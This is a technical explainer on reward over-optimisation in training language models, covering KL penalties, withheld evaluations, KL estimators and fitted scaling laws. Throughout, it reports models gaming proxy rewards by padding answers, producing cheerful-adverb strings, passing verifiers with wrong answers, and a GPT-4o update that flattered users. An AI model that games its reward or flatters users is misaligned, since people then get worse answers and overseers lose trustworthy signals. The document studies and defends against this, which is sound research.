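# KL penalties and withheld evaluations as defences against reward over-optimisation

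## Proxy rewards, over-optimisation and the two defences

Reward over-optimisation happens when a system's score keeps rising in training while its performance on the task the score is meant to measure gets worse. Large language models are at risk because developers shape much of their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can only approximate what people want from an answer, and with enough optimisation the model learns responses that score well because the approximation is wrong. Two defences are common. A KL penalty lowers the model's reward as it moves away from the model it started as (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). A withheld evaluation is a test of quality whose results are never used in training.

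### Training on a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the probability of that response to a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over responses or actions is called a policy. Training usually starts from a model that has learned to predict text and then, through supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good example responses. Developers freeze one copy of this model, called the reference policy, and keep training another, called simply the policy.

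*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of the method, using a model that summarises Reddit posts. People compare two summaries of the same post and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each summary a numerical score, and the difference between two scores is its estimate of the log-odds that a person would prefer the first summary to the second. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm shifts probability towards the summaries that scored well. The reward model is used so that this cycle can repeat many thousands of times without a human reading each output.

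In mathematics and programming, the reward can instead come from a verifier, such as an answer key or a suite of software tests, that checks the response automatically. A verifier is also an approximation, though it looks much safer than a model of human taste. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a check on the final answer gives the same mark to a careful derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

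The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, whatever its source. The true reward is what the designers want, and in practice nobody can write it down or compute it. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task.

### Longer answers

Length is a common example. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course on training language models that people who compare chatbot answers tend to prefer the longer one because it seems more thorough and trustworthy. The reward model learns this preference too. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots the scores of 4,000 model outputs against their lengths and finds a strong correlation, though nobody had asked for length. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits. When the edit also made the summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the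 time, compared with 76.4% for people.

Reinforcement learning then increases response length, as it does any feature that raises the reward. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter models against reward models on three datasets. On WebGPT, a collection of questions that call for long answers, the average response grew from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the higher reward came from length alone, they sorted responses into 20-token bands and compared scores within each band before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained within bands, and the other 98% came from responses moving into longer bands. On a set of technical questions, about 53% of the gain remained.

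They also dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length. Judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, only slightly below the 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. However, the judges were language models simulating human preferences, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may favour length too.

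Some of the extra length may be useful, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues found that correcting for length reduced people's preference for their trained model's summaries over human-written ones by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the model's summaries in about 65% of comparisons. However, the reward model gives longer summaries higher scores whether or not the extra length helps, and nothing in the training signal distinguishes the two cases.

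### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "overoptimization" to mean optimising against an imperfect reward model until the true objective suffers. In their experiments, the true reward first rises and later falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define over-optimisation more precisely as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. They and many others use "reward hacking" as a synonym, but it is useful to distinguish the terms because reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, while over-optimisation is a stage of training. For example, a policy can pad its answers on some prompts, which is reward hacking, while its answers as a whole are still improving.

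Overfitting is a different failure and needs a different test. A model overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning the pattern behind them, so its score improves on those examples but gets worse on fresh examples of the same task. The standard check is to hold some examples back from training and score the model on them with the same measure.

Testing on held-out prompts can miss over-optimisation entirely. Suppose a policy has learned that long answers score well. It will write long answers to new prompts too, and the reward model will score them highly. The policy has generalised, but what it has learned is how to get high scores from the reward model. Lambert makes the same distinction in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where an over-optimised model really does improve at the proxy and the fault lies in the measure. Held-out prompts therefore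 help only if something other than the proxy reward scores the answers.

The two failures overlap when the reward model itself overfits the comparisons it was trained on. The policy can then exploit accidental quirks as well as the raters' genuine biases. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. A second reward model can therefore expose quirks peculiar to the first, but it does little to catch a bias towards longer answers, since both models would have learned that from the same raters.

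The early papers use terms loosely, which can confuse readers. Stiennon and colleagues write in a figure caption that optimisation against their reward model eventually "overfits", but in the text they call the same result over-optimisation, which is the better term.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The KL penalty needs a number for the distance between the policy and its reference. Take a response y to a prompt x. The policy π gives it probability π(y|x) and the reference policy gives it π_ref(y|x). The log-ratio log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy:

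KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose only two responses are possible, a short answer and a long one. The reference policy produces each half the time. After training, the policy produces the long one 90% of the time.

| Response | Reference policy | Trained policy | Log-ratio | Log-ratio × trained policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
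| Long | 0.5 | 0.9 | ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 | 0.529 |
| Short | 0.5 | 0.1 | ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 | −0.161 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.368 |

So the policy has moved about 0.37 nats. Averaging over the reference policy's responses instead, with the ratio turned upside down, gives 0.51 nats for the same pair of distributions. The order of the two policies matters, and for this reason KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although people who train models often call it one. (Lambert admits to having done so in his own lectures, until a viewer corrected him.)

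The direction of the divergence matters in practice. Because the average runs over the trained policy's own responses, the divergence depends on how probable those responses are under the reference policy. If the policy in the example stopped writing short answers altogether, the divergence would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the other direction it would be infinite, because the reference policy still writes short answers half the time and the trained policy never does. Losing variety therefore adds fairly little to the divergence. The increase is much larger when the trained policy writes things the reference policy almost never writes. For example, a policy that always gives one response to which the reference policy assigned a probability of one in a thousand has a divergence of ln 1000, about 6.9 nats. If the reference policy gave that response no probability at all, the divergence would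 be infinite.

This direction is also easier to estimate. The policy already generates responses during training, so the developers only need to compute each response's probability under both models and average the log-ratios. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

### The KL penalty and the withheld evaluation

With a KL penalty, training maximises the proxy reward minus a price for movement. If r(x, y) is the proxy reward, each response earns

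R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

and on average over the policy's responses the second term comes to β times the KL divergence. The coefficient β is a price per nat: a high β keeps the policy close to its reference and a low one lets it roam. A KL budget works instead as a hard limit, under which the policy takes as much proxy reward as it can without moving more than a fixed number of nats. Aouad and colleagues call such a limit the consensus recipe against over-optimisation. The reasoning behind both is that a reward model has learned from responses much like the reference policy's, so its scores deserve most trust there. Stiennon and colleagues give this as one purpose of the term. The other is to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response.

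The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the movement is an improvement. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty's coefficient, the average WebGPT answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but length still explained about 85% of the remaining gain in reward. On a dialogue dataset, the stronger penalty did not shorten the answers (97 tokens, against 94 under the standard penalty).

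In a withheld evaluation, developers measure the quality of the trained policy, or of several versions from different points in training, using a method that had no part in the reward, such as fresh human judgements, a different set of tests or an expert reading. If the proxy reward has gone up and the withheld result has gone down, the policy has over-optimised, and the developers can go back to an earlier version. The evaluation does not restrain the policy. Its results must stay out of the reward to remain useful, because otherwise the policy can learn to exploit the evaluation's errors as well.

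A withheld evaluation also has to measure the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with nearly anything. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's account of the company's review, part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The offline benchmark results were good and test users preferred the new version. Some expert testers had said that it felt off, but no evaluation used in the release decision tracked sycophancy.

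### Where the defences came from

The KL penalty predates chatbots. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. They started with a small network trained on 30,000 songs to write melodies, but 63% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. They wrote a reward from textbook rules of composition, which they knew were incomplete, and kept a frozen copy of the network as the prior policy. Training with both the reward and the penalty almost eliminated the repetition, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A version trained on the rules alone drifted so far that its notes were close to random, as measured by the original network's probabilities.

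Jaques and colleagues also ran into reward hacking. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, the network learned to score well by writing a single nitrogen atom over and over, or a long chain of carbons. They changed the reward to rule these out, but the trained generator still tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules. This was partly because carbon was already very likely under the frozen copy, so the KL term penalised it little.

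*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the KL penalty to large pretrained language models, with a reward learned from people's choices. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings of cheerful adverbs instead of sentences. In another case, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, in a way that left the penalty still favouring natural language. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not stop the model from learning, overnight, to write the sexually explicit content that labellers had been told to rate lowest.

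The same work had a problem with evaluation. The summarisation model trained on 60,000 human labels often copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on the Reddit posts and 84% on the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and warned that judging a model with the same group of people who trained it is "perilous". Some of their own evaluation was not withheld by the definition above, because in runs that gathered labels during training, they added the validation labels to the reward model's training data.

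A year later Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising the labellers more closely, and the labellers' choices then agreed with the researchers' 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. They also combined the penalty and human evaluation in one experiment. They trained policies with different values of β, so that some stayed near the reference policy and others moved far from it, and asked people to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but when policies moved far enough from the reference, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

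## What the KL penalty does to the policy

If training exactly maximises the penalised reward, a short formula gives the resulting policy for each value of β. Real training only approximates that maximum, but the formula shows which responses the penalty holds back and which it doesn't.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

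The first sum is the average proxy reward and the second is the KL divergence. To find the best policy, take each response's reference probability, multiply it by exp(r(y)/β), and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Rearranging this definition gives r(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z. If we put that in place of the reward in J, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

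J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only policy that maximises J. Lambert's textbook gives the same derivation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the result as a tilt of the reference policy towards high-reward responses.

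The reward r and β appear in the formula only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless we know the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses, which keeps β comparable between their own runs.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy gives one of three responses to a prompt. It gives a good answer 30% of the time, a dull one 69.9% of the time, and a hack, which fools the reward model, one time in a thousand. The proxy rewards are 1 for the good answer, 0 for the dull one and 2 for the hack. The formula gives these optimal policies:

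| β | Good answer | Dull answer | Hack | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 53.6% | 45.9% | 0.5% | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 85.0% | 7.1% | 7.9% | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 66.2% | 1.0% | 32.8% | 1.32 | 2.38 |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | under 0.001% | 98.7% | 1.99 | 6.76 |

If only the good answer has any real value, its column shows the true reward. It rises to 85% and then falls almost to zero, while the average proxy reward rises throughout the table. This is over-optimisation, and it happens even with the KL penalty applied and the maximisation done perfectly.

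The hack starts out 300 times rarer than the good answer, and its extra point of reward multiplies its odds against the good answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.2 that factor is 148, so the hack is still the rarer of the two. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. The two responses are equally common at β = 1/ln 300, or about 0.175. Near that point small changes in β have a large effect, and lowering it from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the hack's probability from 33% to 72%.

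### The penalty as a Bayesian update

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior distribution by how well each possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the result to give a posterior distribution. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the fit to the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

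One example is a reward r equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and the optimal policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Setting β = 0.5 squares this probability, as though two independent judges had both passed the text, so a lower β counts the same evidence more times. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states, so it also covers tasks with many steps.

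On this reading, the penalty is useful because the prior supplies everything the reward leaves out. Ziegler and colleagues deliberately relied on this in their style experiments, where they asked people to judge only the style of a text and left the KL term to keep it coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or splits it among those that tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be bad even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should be able to produce more than one text.

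The Bayesian account also shows the limits of the KL penalty's protection. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two failures: the posterior can be the wrong target because the reward misstates what people want, or training can fail to reach the posterior. Bayes' rule treats the reward as accurate evidence. In the worked example, the hack's reward of 2 counts as strong evidence that the answer is excellent, offset only by how rarely the reference policy wrote it. They admit that their account gives little help with choosing settings such as β.

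### Responses with equal reward

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β]

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) states this ratio in work on image generators. When the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the two responses keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, whatever the penalty strength β.

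This matters most with a verifier that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers to a problem are correct, 5% are wrong but accepted by the verifier, and the other 75% are rejected.

| β | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Accepted errors among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% | 20% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 20% |
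| 0.2 | 78.4% | 19.6% | 2.0% | 20% |
| Close to 0 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 20% |

Accepted errors and correct answers both become four times as common. No value of β favours the correct answer, because the penalty depends only on the two policies' probabilities, which don't show which answer is right. If the reference policy had made the error more often than it got the problem right, so would the optimal policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves more generally that no regularisation that uses only the policy and the verifier can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

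In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) describe the optimal policy as a filter on the accepted responses that changes how often they appear but not their mix. This holds for each prompt separately, so they warn that the share of errors among passes can still change when prompts are pooled. Suppose the reference policy passes 90% of the time on an easy prompt, always correctly, and 10% of the time on a hard one, where 90% of its passes are errors. Across both prompts, 9% of passes are errors. With β close to 0, the policy passes every time on both prompts and the pooled share rises to 45%, although the mix on each prompt is unchanged. In Li and colleagues' test environment, this effect alone raised the pooled share by 0.057. Calculating the share for each prompt and then averaging avoids the problem, and gives 45% both before and after.

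The result is exact only at the optimum. Actual training takes small steps on parameters that all prompts share, and Li and colleagues find that this can push accepted errors above or below the inherited share.

### How far a rare behaviour can spread

The KL divergence also limits how common any behaviour can become, whatever the reward. Sort all responses into two groups, those that show the behaviour and those that don't. Let q be the probability of the behaviour under the reference policy and p its probability under the trained policy. The total divergence then splits into three parts:

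KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL₂(p, q) + p · (KL within the behaviour) + (1 − p) · (KL within the rest)

where KL₂ is the divergence of the yes-or-no outcome alone:

KL₂(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The other two parts measure how the trained policy has rearranged probability inside each group, and neither can be negative. So KL₂(p, q) can't exceed the total. For a behaviour that the reference policy shows once in 10,000 responses, the limits are:

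| Total KL (nats) | Highest possible rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 9.2 | 100% |

The last row follows from ln 10,000 = 9.21. In general, making a behaviour certain takes ln(1/q) nats of KL divergence, where q is its probability under the reference policy, so a behaviour a thousand times rarer takes only 6.9 nats more.

These limits are loose at the divergences used in practice. One of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments aimed for 8 nats on continuations of only 24 tokens, which is enough to raise the frequency of a behaviour from one in 10,000 to about 90%. A policy need not reach its limit. In the worked example, the policy at β = 0.2 has moved 2.38 nats, which would allow the hack a share of up to 44%. Its actual share is 33%, because some of the divergence comes from replacing dull answers with good ones.

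Developers usually report KL as an average over prompts, so the limit applies to the average rate of the behaviour and constrains its rate on any particular kind of prompt much less. A policy could show our one-in-10,000 behaviour every time on 1% of prompts and match the reference policy on all the others, with an average KL of 0.09 nats. Averaging over tokens makes such changes even harder to see. If a single token decides whether the behaviour happens, and the response otherwise continues as the reference policy would, then 9.2 nats spread over 500 tokens is only 0.018 nats per token. The limit also covers only how often something happens, which offers little protection when rewards are heavy-tailed and rare responses can have enormous scores.

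### Adding the penalty to training

Summing over every possible response is impossible, so training code estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses. In the typical implementation Lambert gives, the policy and the reference model both process each finished response, and the code adds up the log-ratios of its tokens. This requires keeping the reference model in memory and making an extra pass through it for every response.

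The result can go into either the reward or the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In the first method, which Ziegler and colleagues used, the code subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm treats the penalised reward as a plain number and makes responses more or less likely accordingly. In the second, the code adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiates it directly with respect to the model's parameters. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), the second method spread with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. The choice of method can change what the penalty does.

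### Estimating KL from samples

Three estimators are common, usually known as k1, k2 and k3. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, popularised the alternatives to k1 in a blog post. For a response or token y sampled from the policy:

- k1 = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]
- k2 = ½ · (log[π(y)/π_ref(y)])²
- k3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

k1 averages to the KL divergence by definition, but individual values vary widely and can be negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* calls k1's high variance notorious and proposes a Rao–Blackwellised alternative, which replaces part of the sampling with an exact average. k3 adds a term to k1 that averages to zero and tends to cancel k1's fluctuations. k2 is slightly wrong on average, but it is never negative and varies little.

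The choice between a long and a short answer, each with reference probability 50%, shows the difference. Suppose that training has so far raised the long answer to 60%:

| Sampled answer | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (60% of samples) | 0.182 | 0.0166 | 0.0157 |
| Short (40% of samples) | −0.223 | 0.0249 | 0.0269 |
| Average | 0.0201 | 0.0199 | 0.0201 |

A single sample of k1 is off by a factor of about ten either way, while k2 and k3 are always close. They have this advantage only when the policies are similar. Once the long answer's probability reaches 90%, k3 varies about as much as k1, and k2 averages 0.28 when the true divergence is 0.37.

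### When a good estimate gives the wrong gradient

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a good estimate of the KL divergence can still push the policy in the wrong direction when developers put it in the loss. Training follows the gradient, the rate at which the divergence changes as the parameters change. Changing the policy affects the divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response. Differentiating an estimate computed on fixed samples captures only the change in the log-ratios.

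*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) adds that the problem disappears when the samples come from a fixed distribution, because then there is no change in sampling to miss. But the KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so it always has the problem.

With k1, the result is no penalty at all. Its gradient averages exactly zero, because probabilities must add up to 1 and any increase for one response comes out of the others. With k2 the result is correct, although k2 itself is a biased estimate. With k3, training minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π). For the long and short answers, the pull back towards the reference policy (per unit change in the long answer's probability) is:

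| Long answer's probability | Correct pull | k1 in the loss | k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.44 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | 49.5 |

While the policy is near its reference, k3 is almost right. Further away it resists the loss of short answers far too strongly. This might sound like extra safety, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) is a weak defence against new behaviour, since it averages over the reference policy's responses and hacks are rare among those. Tang and Munos give the optimum for this reversed penalty as β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the worked example, it changes the hack's share considerably:

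| β | Hack's share, intended penalty | Hack's share, reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 94% |

So a developer who chose β = 1 expecting the hack to stay under 1% could get it in a third of responses. In exchange, the dull answer stays at 3% or above in every row. Responses with equal reward still keep their reference odds, so the reversed penalty is no better at separating correct answers from accepted errors.

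These figures treat a response as a single choice. For real text, Tang and Munos point out another error, which is that code that adds up a separate KL loss at each token ignores how an early token affects the later ones. An opening word may lead into a passage where the two policies differ greatly, but the token-level loss doesn't penalise that word for the difference. With k3, the gradient of the summed loss is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

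Subtracting k1 from the reward avoids both errors, since the algorithm then adjusts the probability of each response according to its total log-ratio. Subtracting k3 from the reward is much worse. When 90% of the policy's answers are long, k3 is 0.14 for a long answer and 2.39 for a short one. The policy is therefore penalised more for the short answers it has nearly stopped giving, which drives it away from its reference.

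Shah and colleagues tested these combinations by training two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics with an answer key:

| Estimator and place | Correct gradient? | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable, with the best scores |
| k1 in the loss | No | Often unstable, otherwise much like no penalty |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β tried |
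| k3 in the loss | No | Stable, with lower scores |

At β = 0.05, moving from k3 in the loss to k1 in the reward improved Qwen's scores by 6% in relative terms on mathematics and by 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%). So k1 in the reward looks like the better default, but the experiments don't show that it helps most on unfamiliar tasks, because only Qwen followed that pattern. Shah and colleagues didn't measure reward hacking, so the much larger hack share calculated above remains a prediction.

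*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found similar behaviour in diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually refining it. With k1 in the loss, the policy drifted freely and the estimated KL fell far below zero, even though a true KL divergence can't be negative. Training stayed smooth with k2.

Tang and Munos say the correct gradient makes a significant difference when the policy has moved far from the reference model, and the table of pulls shows the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, claims that nearly every GRPO implementation has the k3 error. It advises reporting which estimator was used and where, and putting the penalty in the reward until software libraries adopt a corrected k3. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes another fix, an estimator that takes its value from k3 and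 its gradient from k2.

The corrections become harder when the samples come from an older copy of the policy, as in large training runs that generate responses and update the model at the same time. Shah and colleagues note that none of the four combinations has a correct gradient in that case. In their experiments, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

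### Choosing β and setting a budget

The simplest approach is to fix β in advance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target divergence instead and let β vary:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

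new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 12, the error is 0.5. The limit cuts this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double, so the divergence can stay above its target for a while.

The controller also lowers β when the policy's KL divergence is below the target, and keeps lowering it until the divergence rises. An adaptive β therefore pushes the divergence up towards the target as well as limiting it, even if the true reward peaked at a smaller divergence.

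GRPO also changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward, but less visibly. It usually divides each reward r by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Because only r/β matters, this has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt that the policy passes half the time and about 0.1 on one that it passes 1% of the time. With the same β, the penalty is then about five times weaker, relative to the reward, on the harder prompt.

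Under a hard KL budget, the optimal policy has the same form, π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with β set so that the policy uses exactly the budget, as long as there is more reward to gain. In the worked example, a budget of 1.07 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.3. The two defences differ when a reward is unexpectedly high. If the hack's proxy reward turns out to be 4 instead of 2, the hack's share jumps from 8% to 99% with β fixed at 0.3, but the rare-behaviour limit keeps it below 24% with the budget fixed at 1.07 nats. A budget is therefore safer if developers don't trust the size of the highest rewards.

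The easiest way to stay within a KL budget is to train without a penalty and stop when the divergence reaches the limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as this early stopping.

### The limit on each update

PPO, the algorithm that trained the Reddit summarisers, has its own limit on policy changes, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. PPO collects a batch of responses from the current policy and takes several training steps on it. For each action in the batch, it divides the probability under the updated policy by the probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once this ratio leaves the narrow range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, PPO gives no further credit for moving it in the same direction. Some versions use a KL term for the same purpose, so a single training run can contain two KL terms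 with different meanings.

Clipping keeps each update small enough for the batch to remain representative, but it measures each change from the latest policy, so small changes can accumulate. With ε = 0.2, a response that gained the full 20% at every update would go from a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty in 38 updates without any single update breaking the limit. The KL penalty measures change from the frozen reference policy, so it penalises the accumulated change. The training objective used by He and colleagues includes both terms, with the clipped ratio taken against the previous policy and the KL divergence against the reference.

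The difference between clipping and a KL penalty matters for training on automatically checked tasks, where Li and colleagues note that developers often use a small KL penalty or none. Clipping still stabilises training, but it doesn't limit how far the policy eventually moves.

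## How true reward changes as optimisation against a reward model increases

Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to show that optimising against a reward model first improves summaries and later makes them worse. Measuring this change in detail with human judges would cost too much, because neighbouring points on the curve differ only slightly and each needs many judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model in place of the human judges. Many later experiments copy their design.

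### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues defined the true reward as the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. It came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. The policies started as GPT-3 models trained on human demonstrations, and most had 1.2 billion parameters.

A policy wrote pairs of responses to each prompt, and the gold model labelled the response it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept 10,000 for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the variance was 1.

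They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in all but one experiment. The other was best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n never changes the model's parameters, but the responses it keeps follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the reference policy depends only on n. A single response is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the proxy reward, while the best of n falls at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1). If no two responses tie, the divergence between these densities is

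KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing from 10 responses therefore moves the policy 1.4 nats, and choosing from 1,000 moves it 5.9.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it ranked a muddled answer about tornadoes highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top response described a pothole, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's (0.55 against 0.48). Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The pothole's score also suggests that the gold model is unreliable at scoring answers to riddles.

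### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root makes sense because KL grows with the square of a small change. In the earlier example of long and short answers, raising the long answer's probability from 50% to 60% costs 0.020 nats, and raising it to 70% costs 0.082, about four times as much for twice the shift. The average gold score R then followed two formulas:

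Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method and reward model. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient, although they share a symbol. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β sets how fast the gains shrink.

The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log d. This gives:

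| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | about 7.4 times the peak's |

(One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the peak's position in d.)

With the invented values α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, true reward under the best-of-n law peaks at d = 2.25. This is a KL divergence of about 5 nats, or n of about 430.

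| n | KL (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.99 |
| 430 | 5.1 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.94 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.85 |

True reward is nearly flat around its peak, so choosing an n two or three times too large or too small loses almost none of the gain. Losing all of it would take a KL divergence of 20 nats, or about 1.7 billion samples per prompt.

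The peak for reinforcement learning is harder to locate in advance because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20, whereas the same change moves the best-of-n peak by a factor of only 1.6. A KL budget that suits one reward model could therefore be far too tight or too loose for a slightly different one.

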